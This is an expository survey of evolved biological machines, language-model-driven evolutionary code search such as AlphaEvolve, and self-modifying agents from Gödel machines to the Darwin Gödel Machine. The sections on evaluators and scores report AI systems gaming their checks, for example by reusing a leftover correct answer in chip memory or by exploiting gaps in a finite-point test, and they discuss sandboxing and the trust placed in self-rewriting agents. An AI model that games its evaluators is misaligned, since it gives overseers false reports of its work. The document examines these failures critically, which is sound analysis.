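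Anthrobots, which a group at Tufts University reported in 2023, involve even less design. Each grows from a single cell taken from an adult human airway. The researchers adjust the growth conditions so that the cilia end up on the outside, where they let the cluster of cells swim. Nobody carves anthrobots, and no algorithm chooses their shape. They vary in size, shape and movement. In one experiment, groups of anthrobots settled across a scratch in a layer of nerve cells, and the nerve cells grew back underneath. The researchers did not know how the anthrobots caused this.

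Kriegman and colleagues had pointed out that experimenters who grow tissue in this way have little control over its structure, and therefore over what it does. Anthrobots take less work to make than xenobots, but their makers decide less about the result.

### Whether the old contrasts still hold

Bongard and Levin, two members of the xenobot team, replied to Nicholson in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021). They agree with him that life does not resemble clockwork, but argue that modern machines do not either. Algorithms evolve robots and jet engines, factories build other machines, and trained systems often do what people asked in ways nobody expected. They conclude that being designed, predictable and made by people no longer distinguishes machines from living things.

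Bongard and Levin's best point is that nobody writes down a neural network's weights beforehand, because training sets them. They therefore suggest that it is more useful to think about specifications for the algorithms that build machines than for the machines themselves. But a finished network is a list of numbers that anyone can copy exactly. It meets Nicholson's first condition much better than a cell does, and better than Thompson's tone detector, which performed worse on another chip of the same model.

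The two sides mean different things by "efficiency". Bongard and Levin concede that evolved machines are often inefficient, since they inherit parts that once did something else and may have several modules with overlapping functions. Nicholson used the word to mean that a machine repeats the same steps in every cycle, which an evolved machine can do even if its design is wasteful. He says that motor proteins are more efficient than motors built by people in the ordinary sense of useful work for a given amount of energy. Bongard and Levin's concession therefore does little to settle whether machines have his third property.

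Bongard and Levin's answer on interruption is weaker still. They say that modern machines are hard to take apart and explain piece by piece, and that people cannot describe what such machines do separately from the technology around them. This may be true of a large neural network, but its operators can still stop it, copy it, examine every number in it and start it again, whereas a cell does not survive equivalent treatment. The difference matters for control, because people can pause a system they don't understand only if it survives being stopped.

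The argument that machines can now evolve does little to rebut Nicholson, who said in 2013 that natural or artificial origin was not the important difference between organisms and machines. It is a stronger objection to definitions of life based on evolutionary history.

Bongard and Levin also accept that living things still differ from machines in two ways. Living things have similar structures and functions at many scales, which most machines lack, and their parts pursue goals of their own. A tadpole's cells, tissues and organs each adjust to disturbances, and sometimes compete, while the tadpole itself looks for food. Bongard and Levin see no deep reason why engineers could not build machines like this, and expect to see them soon. The xenobots offer only limited support for this forecast, because their cells already had these abilities when they came from the frog.

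### What the new definition requires

Bongard and Levin begin close to the traditional definition of a machine. They define it as a device built on rational principles that let people predict its behaviour "(to some threshold of accuracy)" at scales they choose. By this definition, a system that nobody could predict at any useful scale would not be a machine. A machine can be unpredictable in its details, as a xenobot is, if people can predict something else about it, such as its direction of travel.

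Whether a machine counts as predictable depends on the threshold. A fair roulette wheel is unpredictable on each spin but very predictable over 10,000 spins, so it is unpredictable for someone placing one bet and predictable for the casino. Any claim that a machine is or isn't beyond prediction needs the same detail about what is being predicted and for whom.

Later in the paper they propose a new definition, under which a machine is any system that increases and at least partly automates an agent's ability to change the world. Its parts must be several steps removed from raw materials, and it can come from design, evolution or both. This definition covers farm animals and synthetic organisms. It omits the earlier explicit requirement for prediction, but requires that someone can control the system by physical force, signals or persuasion.

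They illustrate the range of control with three ways of moving something that weighs 200 kilograms. A block of aluminium needs a push. A robot may need only a signal, and a person or a complex AI can be given a reason to move later. The less effort it takes to produce a large change in behaviour, the further the system lies towards the persuadable end of their scale. However, a small signal that produces a large effect gives the operator good control only if the effect is the intended one.

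The new definition brings the two sides closer than the titles of their papers suggest. It says that a machine increases an agent's abilities, while Nicholson says that a machine serves a maker or user. He also says that an organism's parts resemble machines because they serve the whole organism. On either account, an elephant's heart is more like a machine than the elephant is, and a wild elephant is hard to count as a machine unless it serves somebody else.

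Redefining "machine" does not answer Nicholson's main claim about cells, though. He was criticising biologists who expected cells to have blueprints, fixed parts and exact routines. If those expectations are wrong, they remain wrong even if "machine" also covers things without blueprints. Bongard and Levin show that his four properties do not describe all machines well, but they do not show that cells have those properties.

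Their argument shows that engineers can build useful things without specifying every part, but not that such things are beyond engineering. The xenobot team chose the building blocks, the goal, the simulated physics and the filters, and changed the constraints when the first designs failed. Engineers who work this way specify the process that produces a machine, then test the result. They give up some knowledge of the details, and how much they can guarantee depends on which behaviour they select for and test.

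### Levin's case for using several descriptions

Levin has since moved away from looking for one correct definition. In a short essay, *Machine Life*, he predicts that the familiar criteria for telling machines from living beings will not survive the next couple of decades, and the introduction calls living things machines. A longer essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, rejects both the view that living things are machines and the view that they are not. He argues that calling something a machine is a proposal about how to deal with it. Treating the body as a mechanical device works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. Experiments will have to determine how a researcher in regenerative medicine should treat cells.

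Levin complains that people who say living things are not machines rarely explain whether they mean old machines, today's machines or anything engineers might ever build. He largely accepts the narrower claim that life is unlike today's machines, but doubts it will stay true for long. He also asks how these critics would classify a being that was half human cells and half engineered circuits. Nicholson's test works for easier cases such as a pacemaker, which serves a wearer who still maintains the rest of the body. With an even mixture, self-maintenance would probably be a matter of degree, and the test would give no clear answer.

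The essay also makes the much broader claim that no formal model captures everything about any system, even a simple algorithm. If so, exceeding our models does not distinguish xenobots from bicycles. To draw a lesson for engineering, one would have to say which behaviour the model misses and whether that behaviour matters to the user.

Part of the disagreement is about what a scientific description is for. Nicholson, in *On being the right size, revisited*, accepts that machine metaphors have been very useful in some experiments, but says they seriously mislead when biologists use them as a theory of what organisms are. Other critics go further, arguing that machines follow a different causal logic from organisms even under the most abstract definition of a machine, which is based on Turing's. Levin answers that scientists have only metaphors, some better than others, and should judge each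 by what it helps them do. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, describe the dispute as perennial. The dispute need not change what either side predicts a xenobot will do when turned upside down.

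## Language models as the source of variation in evolved code, 2022 to 2026

The xenobot team specified a process that produces machines and then tested the results. Programmers can now work this way with ordinary source code. Large language models, neural networks trained to continue text, can write the variants that genetic programming used to produce at random, while selection works as before. The models have learned from a huge amount of human code, so most of their edits run and many use techniques that programmers already know. The result is usually commented source code that a person can read.

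### Mutations that resemble a programmer's edits

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a small model trained on code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub and the short messages describing them. Given a program and a message, the model predicted the edit a programmer would have made.

In one test, the researchers took a function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd. They planted up to five bugs in it, first by misnaming the four variables one after another and then by changing a 2 to a 3. A single mutation had to repair all the bugs. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as bugs were added, and with five bugs it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. If a random change had a one in 20 chance of repairing any particular bug, it would repair all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. The language model could repair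 all five, and its success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which was of a different type.

The test favours the language model because it allowed only one step, whereas evolution normally accumulates small changes. A harder test used a kind of program that the model had not seen in training, which builds simulated two-dimensional walking robots. Starting from one mediocre program written by hand, the search produced hundreds of thousands of programs whose robots could walk. The researchers steered the mutations with messages such as "Small change to make_walker function".

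In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. One was to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in an eight-dimensional grid where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. It evolved programs that generate such sets rather than the sets themselves. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that this helps because short programs can describe many elegant mathematical objects, but not most of the mediocre ones where a search can get stuck.

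Google DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. Its own comparison of the two systems includes these differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of 10 to 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
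| Variants needed from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Measures it can optimise | One | Several at once |

### AlphaEvolve's loop

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), about code that computes on encrypted data, describes the system's workflow. With some details from Georgiev and colleagues, it goes as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, the code that serves as the fitness function.
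2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with the person's instructions.
3. A language model answers with a modified program.
4. The system compiles and runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. Correct programs with high scores enter the database. To preserve variety, the database may keep several separate populations, or the best program of each of many types.
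6. The cycle starts again at step 2.

Calls to a language model are slow and expensive compared with most tests. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mainly used a "search mode", in which the evolving programs are themselves search methods. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One call to the language model can start a search through millions of objects.

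The loop itself does not change during a run. Some newer systems drop this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system in which an agent also edits its own instructions.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Each entry in the product of two 2 by 2 matrices is a sum of two products. The top right entry, for example, is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The four entries together take eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Two of his seven products are

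p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the top right entry. The saving arises because two of the other entries reuse p₁ or p₂.

Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications. Each matrix can also be treated as a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again inside each block product, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1.

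Anyone can check this method without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the second. Each of the 16 entries of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. Expanding the brackets for one entry of the answer gives 16 × 16 = 256 coefficients, one for each pair of entries from the two matrices. Four of these coefficients must be 1 and the other 252 must be 0. A short program can check all 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients almost instantly. If they are right, the method is correct for every pair of 4 by 4 matrices, not just for tested examples.

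AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method had closer precedents than it first seemed. An earlier search had found a method with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 1970 Abraham Waksman published one with 46 for ordinary numbers, but it relies on swapping the order of the factors in a product. It therefore fails when the entries are themselves matrices, because the product of two matrices usually depends on their order. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that a similar 48-multiplication result had been announced before AlphaEvolve's.

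Their own contribution was to remove the complex numbers. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

AB = U⁻¹ (UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) W

so a method for multiplying the two matrices in brackets also gives a method for A and B, with the same number of multiplications but different weights. Dumas and colleagues found a choice of U, V and W that turned AlphaEvolve's complex weights into fractions.

The exact check does not cover the rounding errors that computers introduce when they store numbers to limited precision, so two methods can both pass it and differ in accuracy. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) applied further transformations of the same kind to obtain a version that was more accurate in practice than their first one but needed about a fifth more arithmetic.

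AlphaEvolve's method beats the human designs on the number of multiplications, the measure it was selected for, but this does not make it faster at ordinary sizes. Applied five times over to matrices with 1,024 rows, it needs 48⁵ multiplications, or about 255 million, against 282 million for Strassen's. But it also needs more additions. Dumas and colleagues count about 2.08 billion operations in total for their first version at that size, against about 1.69 billion for Shmuel Winograd's variant of Strassen's method. If both methods run all the way down to single numbers, the new one needs fewer operations in total only once the matrices reach around a billion rows.

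The check also does not explain why 48 multiplications are enough. Dumas and colleagues identified transformations that only rearrange the method's 48 products, and they write that the origins of such symmetries remain unclear. Their remark also covers methods that people found, such as Laderman's for 3 by 3 matrices, so evolution did not cause this gap in understanding.

### What mathematicians could explain

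Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and aimed to report its failures as well as its successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. They judged it good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

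One success produced an explanation as well as an object. Take a prime p and a three-dimensional grid of p × p × p points whose coordinates wrap around, so that counting past p − 1 returns to 0. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and mathematicians want small ones. The researchers scored each program on many large primes at once, to favour constructions that work in general. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with

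p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points, which a patient reader could confirm by listing them. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement is confined to the small remainder. Another Google system, Deep Think, worked out the formula and a proof. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

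In four dimensions, the researchers checked the proof by hand, because AlphaProof could not handle it and they had no exact formula for comparing Deep Think's answer with the sizes they had measured. The proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, a well-studied family of equations, and this link explained the size of the remaining error. The construction was also close to one in a published paper. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, although its language model's training data may have included the ideas.

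For a related problem about Nikodym sets, by contrast, AlphaEvolve's first construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and obtained a better construction that they understood. This led to a separate paper by Tao.

Some of this is lost in search mode, where the result often comes from a chain of specialised search programs, each starting from the best object its predecessors had found. Georgiev and colleagues write that these programs are not easy to interpret. The final object is still well defined, so people can verify and study it, and one such object inspired another paper by Tao. A person may therefore understand an evolved object well but hardly understand the program that found it, even though that program is written in Python.

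In a two-dimensional version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve at first missed the best known size by a wide margin. When the researchers told it that sets of that size were possible, without saying how to build them, it progressed quickly and eventually found several. They report that it always did much better when its users were experts in the problem.

### Uses in working systems, and who measured them

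The 2025 white paper that introduced AlphaEvolve describes an evolved rule that helps decide which machine in a Google data centre should run each job. A badly matched job can use up a machine's memory and leave its processors idle, or the reverse. Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. It also reports that evolved code made one step in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. According to the white paper, engineers preferred the scheduling rule to one from a neural network partly because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

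Google measured these gains on its own systems, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists further uses in circuit design and compiler-generated code but gives no figures. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, so other organisations can now measure its effect on their own systems.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley provided evidence from outside Google in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025). They evolved code for 11 problems in computer systems, mainly using OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve. Most runs took a few hours and cost no more than $20.

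One search evolved a rule for running a computing job cheaply before a deadline. Cloud companies sell spare machines at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take them back at any moment, and the job must spend time on set-up again after each interruption. The best published rule makes a job that has fallen behind take any spare machine it can get, so the job may lose time to repeated set-ups. The evolved rule tracks how reliable the spare machines have been recently, and makes the job wait if they seem unreliable and the deadline allows it. In a simulator, it saved 7% more on average than the published rule and met every deadline. The search used only 30% of the available records of machine availability and the final test used all of them, so most of the test data had not been used in the search.

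Cheng and colleagues say they readily understood the solutions in all their case studies. This is their own judgement, and they did not test whether other people could predict what the code would do. But the account of the waiting rule is a real explanation, because it identifies a fault in the old rule and shows how the new one avoids it. The evolved code was also fairly short, usually the core of one component. The researchers expect code to become harder to keep readable as the tools change larger parts of a system.

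The performance figures call for more caution, since most came from simulators. For software that spreads work across the chips running a language model, the paper reports a fivefold speed-up over the best existing version in its text but a twofold one in its summary table. Some tasks brought no gain. For data transfer between clouds, the evolved program only matched the published cost, and for compressing a language model, it made the model's predictions worse.

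Researchers have also applied similar methods to the software that lays out circuits on FPGAs, the kind of chip on which Thompson evolved his tone detector. In *VPR-Evolve*, Wu, Jafri and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite an open-source layout program separately for each of five circuits. The researchers rebuilt the program and ran it in full for every candidate. Signal delay improved by up to 9.8% and running time by up to 79.3%, but the combined score that guided the search improved by at most 2.7%. The output is a patch that an engineer can review, with a history of every change the system tried and its effect.

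### When the evaluator is wrong

A faulty score can mislead people even when they can read the code, as GenProg's patches had shown. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolution to write programs for graphics chips, and claimed that many of the programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside programmers tried the code and found that some of the speed-ups were false. One program credited with a 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original.

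Sakana's evaluator was meant to reject incorrect programs by comparing their output with the right answer, which it computed using the standard version. But the right answer was still in the chip's memory, and a new program could get the same piece of memory for its own output. The program could then skip much of the calculation, leave the old answer in place, and pass. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found this and other loopholes, and withdrew the claims pending a revision.

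This is specification gaming, like the evolved radio that passed as an oscillator. The source code was public from the start, and outsiders found the fault within about a day by running and reading it. Sakana could have done the same, and a 150-fold speed-up in code that experts had already tuned was a reason to check.

Georgiev and colleagues had the same trouble in mathematics. Some problems require a function that never falls below zero, but an evaluator may check only a finite number of points, and AlphaEvolve found functions that exploited the gaps between them. The researchers concluded that the choice of evaluator was critical. Partial credit also helped. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching cylinders.

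Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Different goals could explain the gap. A mathematical inequality defines exactly what counts as success, while in other scientific problems people may work out what they want only after seeing unsatisfactory results.

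### What the edits contribute

A high final score does not show whether a run invented a new method or adjusted an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 complete runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. AlphaEvolve itself was not among them, but open systems can perform at a similar level. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine problems.

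The researchers used a language model to sort more than 10,000 edits into nine types, and its labels completely matched a human reader's on about three-quarters of a sample. Changes to numerical settings were the most common type. Edits that changed a program's structure were less common but had roughly one and a half times the odds of raising the score.

To find out how much of the gain came from numerical settings alone, they took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems, kept their structure fixed and tuned the numbers with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 cases this equalled or beat the best score of the whole run. In one geometry problem, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning a single earlier program reached 0.886. The evolutionary search was still useful because it produced the structure, but its later stages seem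 to have been an inefficient way of choosing numbers.

About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. Some repetition is probably unavoidable, because short lines recur in most programs, but the share of repeated lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

The study also measured how well scores carried over to new tests. The programming tasks came from contests with public tests, which the search could use, and private ones. On at least 30% of the problems checked, two of the four systems improved their public scores but did worse on the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve and another system both improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points while the other system's program lost 1,610.

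Pelleriti and colleagues went back to 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, were almost never identical to the original, and typically recovered about 76% of its score. Someone who starts such a search can therefore roughly predict how well the next program will score, but not what it will contain.

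## Programs that rewrite themselves, 2003 to 2026

AlphaEvolve rewrites the programs it is evolving but not its own search code. Other systems can edit the code that does the editing, so a later change can remove whatever made earlier changes safe. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed a strict safeguard in which the program must prove that a change is worth making before implementing it. This idea has remained almost entirely theoretical, and the self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026 rely on tests instead.

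### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, what is known about the environment, the program's own initial code and its goal. The program can contain a full description of itself, much as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine did.

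The goal is a utility function, here the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the machine's present state and surroundings. Time spent searching for proofs lowers the expected reward if the machine could have earned rewards in that time.

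The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to prove that running it at a particular moment t₁ would be better than not running it:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

Here s is the machine's complete state, and Env is the state of its environment. The switchbit is a single bit that determines whether the rewrite runs. If the searcher finds a proof in time, the machine sets the bit to 1 and runs the rewrite, which can replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

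The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it waits, including finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. A rewrite would double its total to 2,000 units but delete the proof searcher, preventing further changes. If the machine would otherwise find a rewrite that triples its hourly reward after 100 hours, waiting would yield 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 units. The inequality is then false, so the machine should not accept the first rewrite, even though it is an improvement. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

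The same condition protects the goal, because the machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The proof must also account for all the later changes that a rewrite would lead to.

The proof requirement protects only the goal as people wrote it. A Gödel machine in charge of Wiener's bottle factory would accept only rewrites it could prove would produce more bottles. Schmidhuber notes that if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software. The proofs depend on axioms about the environment, so if those are false, the machine can still make a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof.

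### Why the proofs are hard to get

Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each one time in proportion to its assumed probability. If there are 64 possible instructions and all are equally likely, a particular program of ten instructions has a probability of 1 in 64¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. The search may then take around 10¹⁸ times as long as that program needs to write its proof. Schmidhuber calls this method optimal in a limited sense, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after the original searcher had found a proof that the change was worthwhile.

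For many useful changes, there may be no proof that they help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

In 2013, Bas Steunebrink was trying to build a Gödel machine at IDSIA, in collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI interviewed him about the work in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had written a system called Sleight, in which a running program has about 50 million opportunities a second, on an ordinary desktop computer, to inspect and change its own internal state. He considered that part solved. He was still working on a description,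 inside the system, of how the system itself runs. He also did not know how well automatic theorem provers would cope with code that contains the prover and keeps running while the prover reasons about it.

Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could start such a program and then just wait. He expected that people would have to test and correct a growing AI system much as they do with children, and he was working on a second project that took this approach.

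### Trusting a successor

Self-modifying programs also face a logical difficulty that a faster computer would not remove. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, MIRI, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default action. One part of the agent can suggest a different action, which the agent takes only if it comes with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the default. People can easily see that this design is sound, because the agent either takes the default action or does something provably no worse, and they believe that whatever the agent's theory (its axioms and rules of inference) proves is true.

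The agent needs the same argument to approve a successor that uses the same theory, T, because it cannot foresee every decision the successor will make. So T would have to prove the following for every relevant statement φ:

If T proves φ, then φ is true.

This leads to trouble:

1. Let φ be "0 = 1", which is false. The line then says that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent.
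2. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If T proves the line for 0 = 1, T is therefore inconsistent. It then proves every statement, including that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement.
3. Löb's theorem extends this to every other statement. T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T already proves φ.

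Step 3 follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves the line for some φ. If we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, which means it proves its own consistency. A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts T, and T therefore proves φ.

The agent can thus rely on its successor's proof of a statement only if its own theory already proves that statement, so it has no general reason to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

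Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also applies to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, a machine that carries on unchanged might later find a faulty "proof" for any rewrite, even the best possible one. The machine therefore cannot prove that the rewrite it has found is strictly better than carrying on. This failure is safe but useless, because the machine never changes.

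Schmidhuber answered worries about unprovable improvements by saying that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. That is less convincing here, because people do accept that a successor with the same theory is safe. They believe the theory is sound, which the theory itself cannot prove. This obstacle may not block every rewrite, though. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. Nothing it might discover later could beat starting at once, so it probably doesn't need to trust its future reasoning to prove that it should start.

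Simply giving the agent more trust in itself creates a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step, it reasons that it can wait because at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. As a result, it never presses the button.

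The two researchers describe two partial solutions. One uses a ladder of theories, each of which can prove that the theory below it is sound. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can approve a successor on the sixth, and so on, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom and cannot use this argument again. The other uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one sound, but only for a restricted kind of statement, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", where each moment can be checked by calculation. An agent could use this sequence for any number of rewrites. The researchers could not extend their result to Gödel machines.

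Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would approve similar successors. But Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system that used probabilities to avoid the obstacle fell into the procrastination paradox instead.

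### Tests instead of proofs

Researchers were testing changes that programs made to themselves before anyone proposed requiring proof that such changes would help. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, EURISKO's success depended heavily on a user who judged the results and removed unproductive rules. In the 1990s Schmidhuber's group built learning programs that regularly checked their own history and undid any changes that had not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward.

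The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 applies testing to coding agents. It starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent's code, often called its scaffold, consists of the instructions, tools and control program around a language model. Each of the 80 rounds in a run produces a new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
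2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts more, up to 200 for the most promising agents on the main benchmark.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

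An agent's chance of being chosen as a parent is roughly proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. Under that rule, an agent that solves 30% of tasks and has no offspring is three times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 50% and has four. This gives weaker agents a chance to produce better descendants. Two ancestors of the best agent on the main benchmark, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

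A programmer would recognise the changes. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file instead of all of it, and could replace a particular piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

### What the scores show

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark those agents had not evolved on.

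| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The transfers are the best evidence that the changes were generally useful. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker.

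Scores on the tasks used during the search were partly inflated. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used to compare agents, up from 14.0%, but the gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller. The 50% score on SWE-bench comes from tasks used during the run, so it may also be somewhat too high.

Two control experiments each removed one part of the system. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in the agents could not lead to better edits. Scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off. The second kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later improvement harder. The full system scored higher than either version on both benchmarks.

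On SWE-bench the best evolved agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent with checked results, but worse than the best closed systems. On Polyglot it easily beat Aider, an agent that people had developed and tested on that benchmark for over a year.

Zhang and colleagues used a filtered version of the main benchmark, published by OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. These faults make the absolute scores unreliable. The comparison between the starting agent and the evolved one is less affected, because both used the same model and were run on the same tests.

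Some variants in the project also raised their scores without doing the assigned task, as GenProg's patches and the evolved radio had.

A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the language model fees were substantial. The agents could not change the language model, the benchmark, the rules for keeping the archive or how parents were chosen. They ran in isolated environments with time limits, people monitored them, and the archive recorded where every change came from. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour. They warn that repeated self-modification could produce code that people find hard to understand, though the changes they describe are easy to follow.

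### Better parents and better evidence

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, therefore chooses parents by the combined results of each agent and all its descendants (summarised in Liu, Liu and colleagues, *Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026). Suppose agent X has solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants 60 of 180, while agent Y has solved 24 of 60 and its descendants 108 of 180. X's own score is higher, at 50% against 40%. But X's family has solved 90 of 240 tasks, or 37.5%, while Y's has solved 132, or 55%, so the system is more likely to choose Y.

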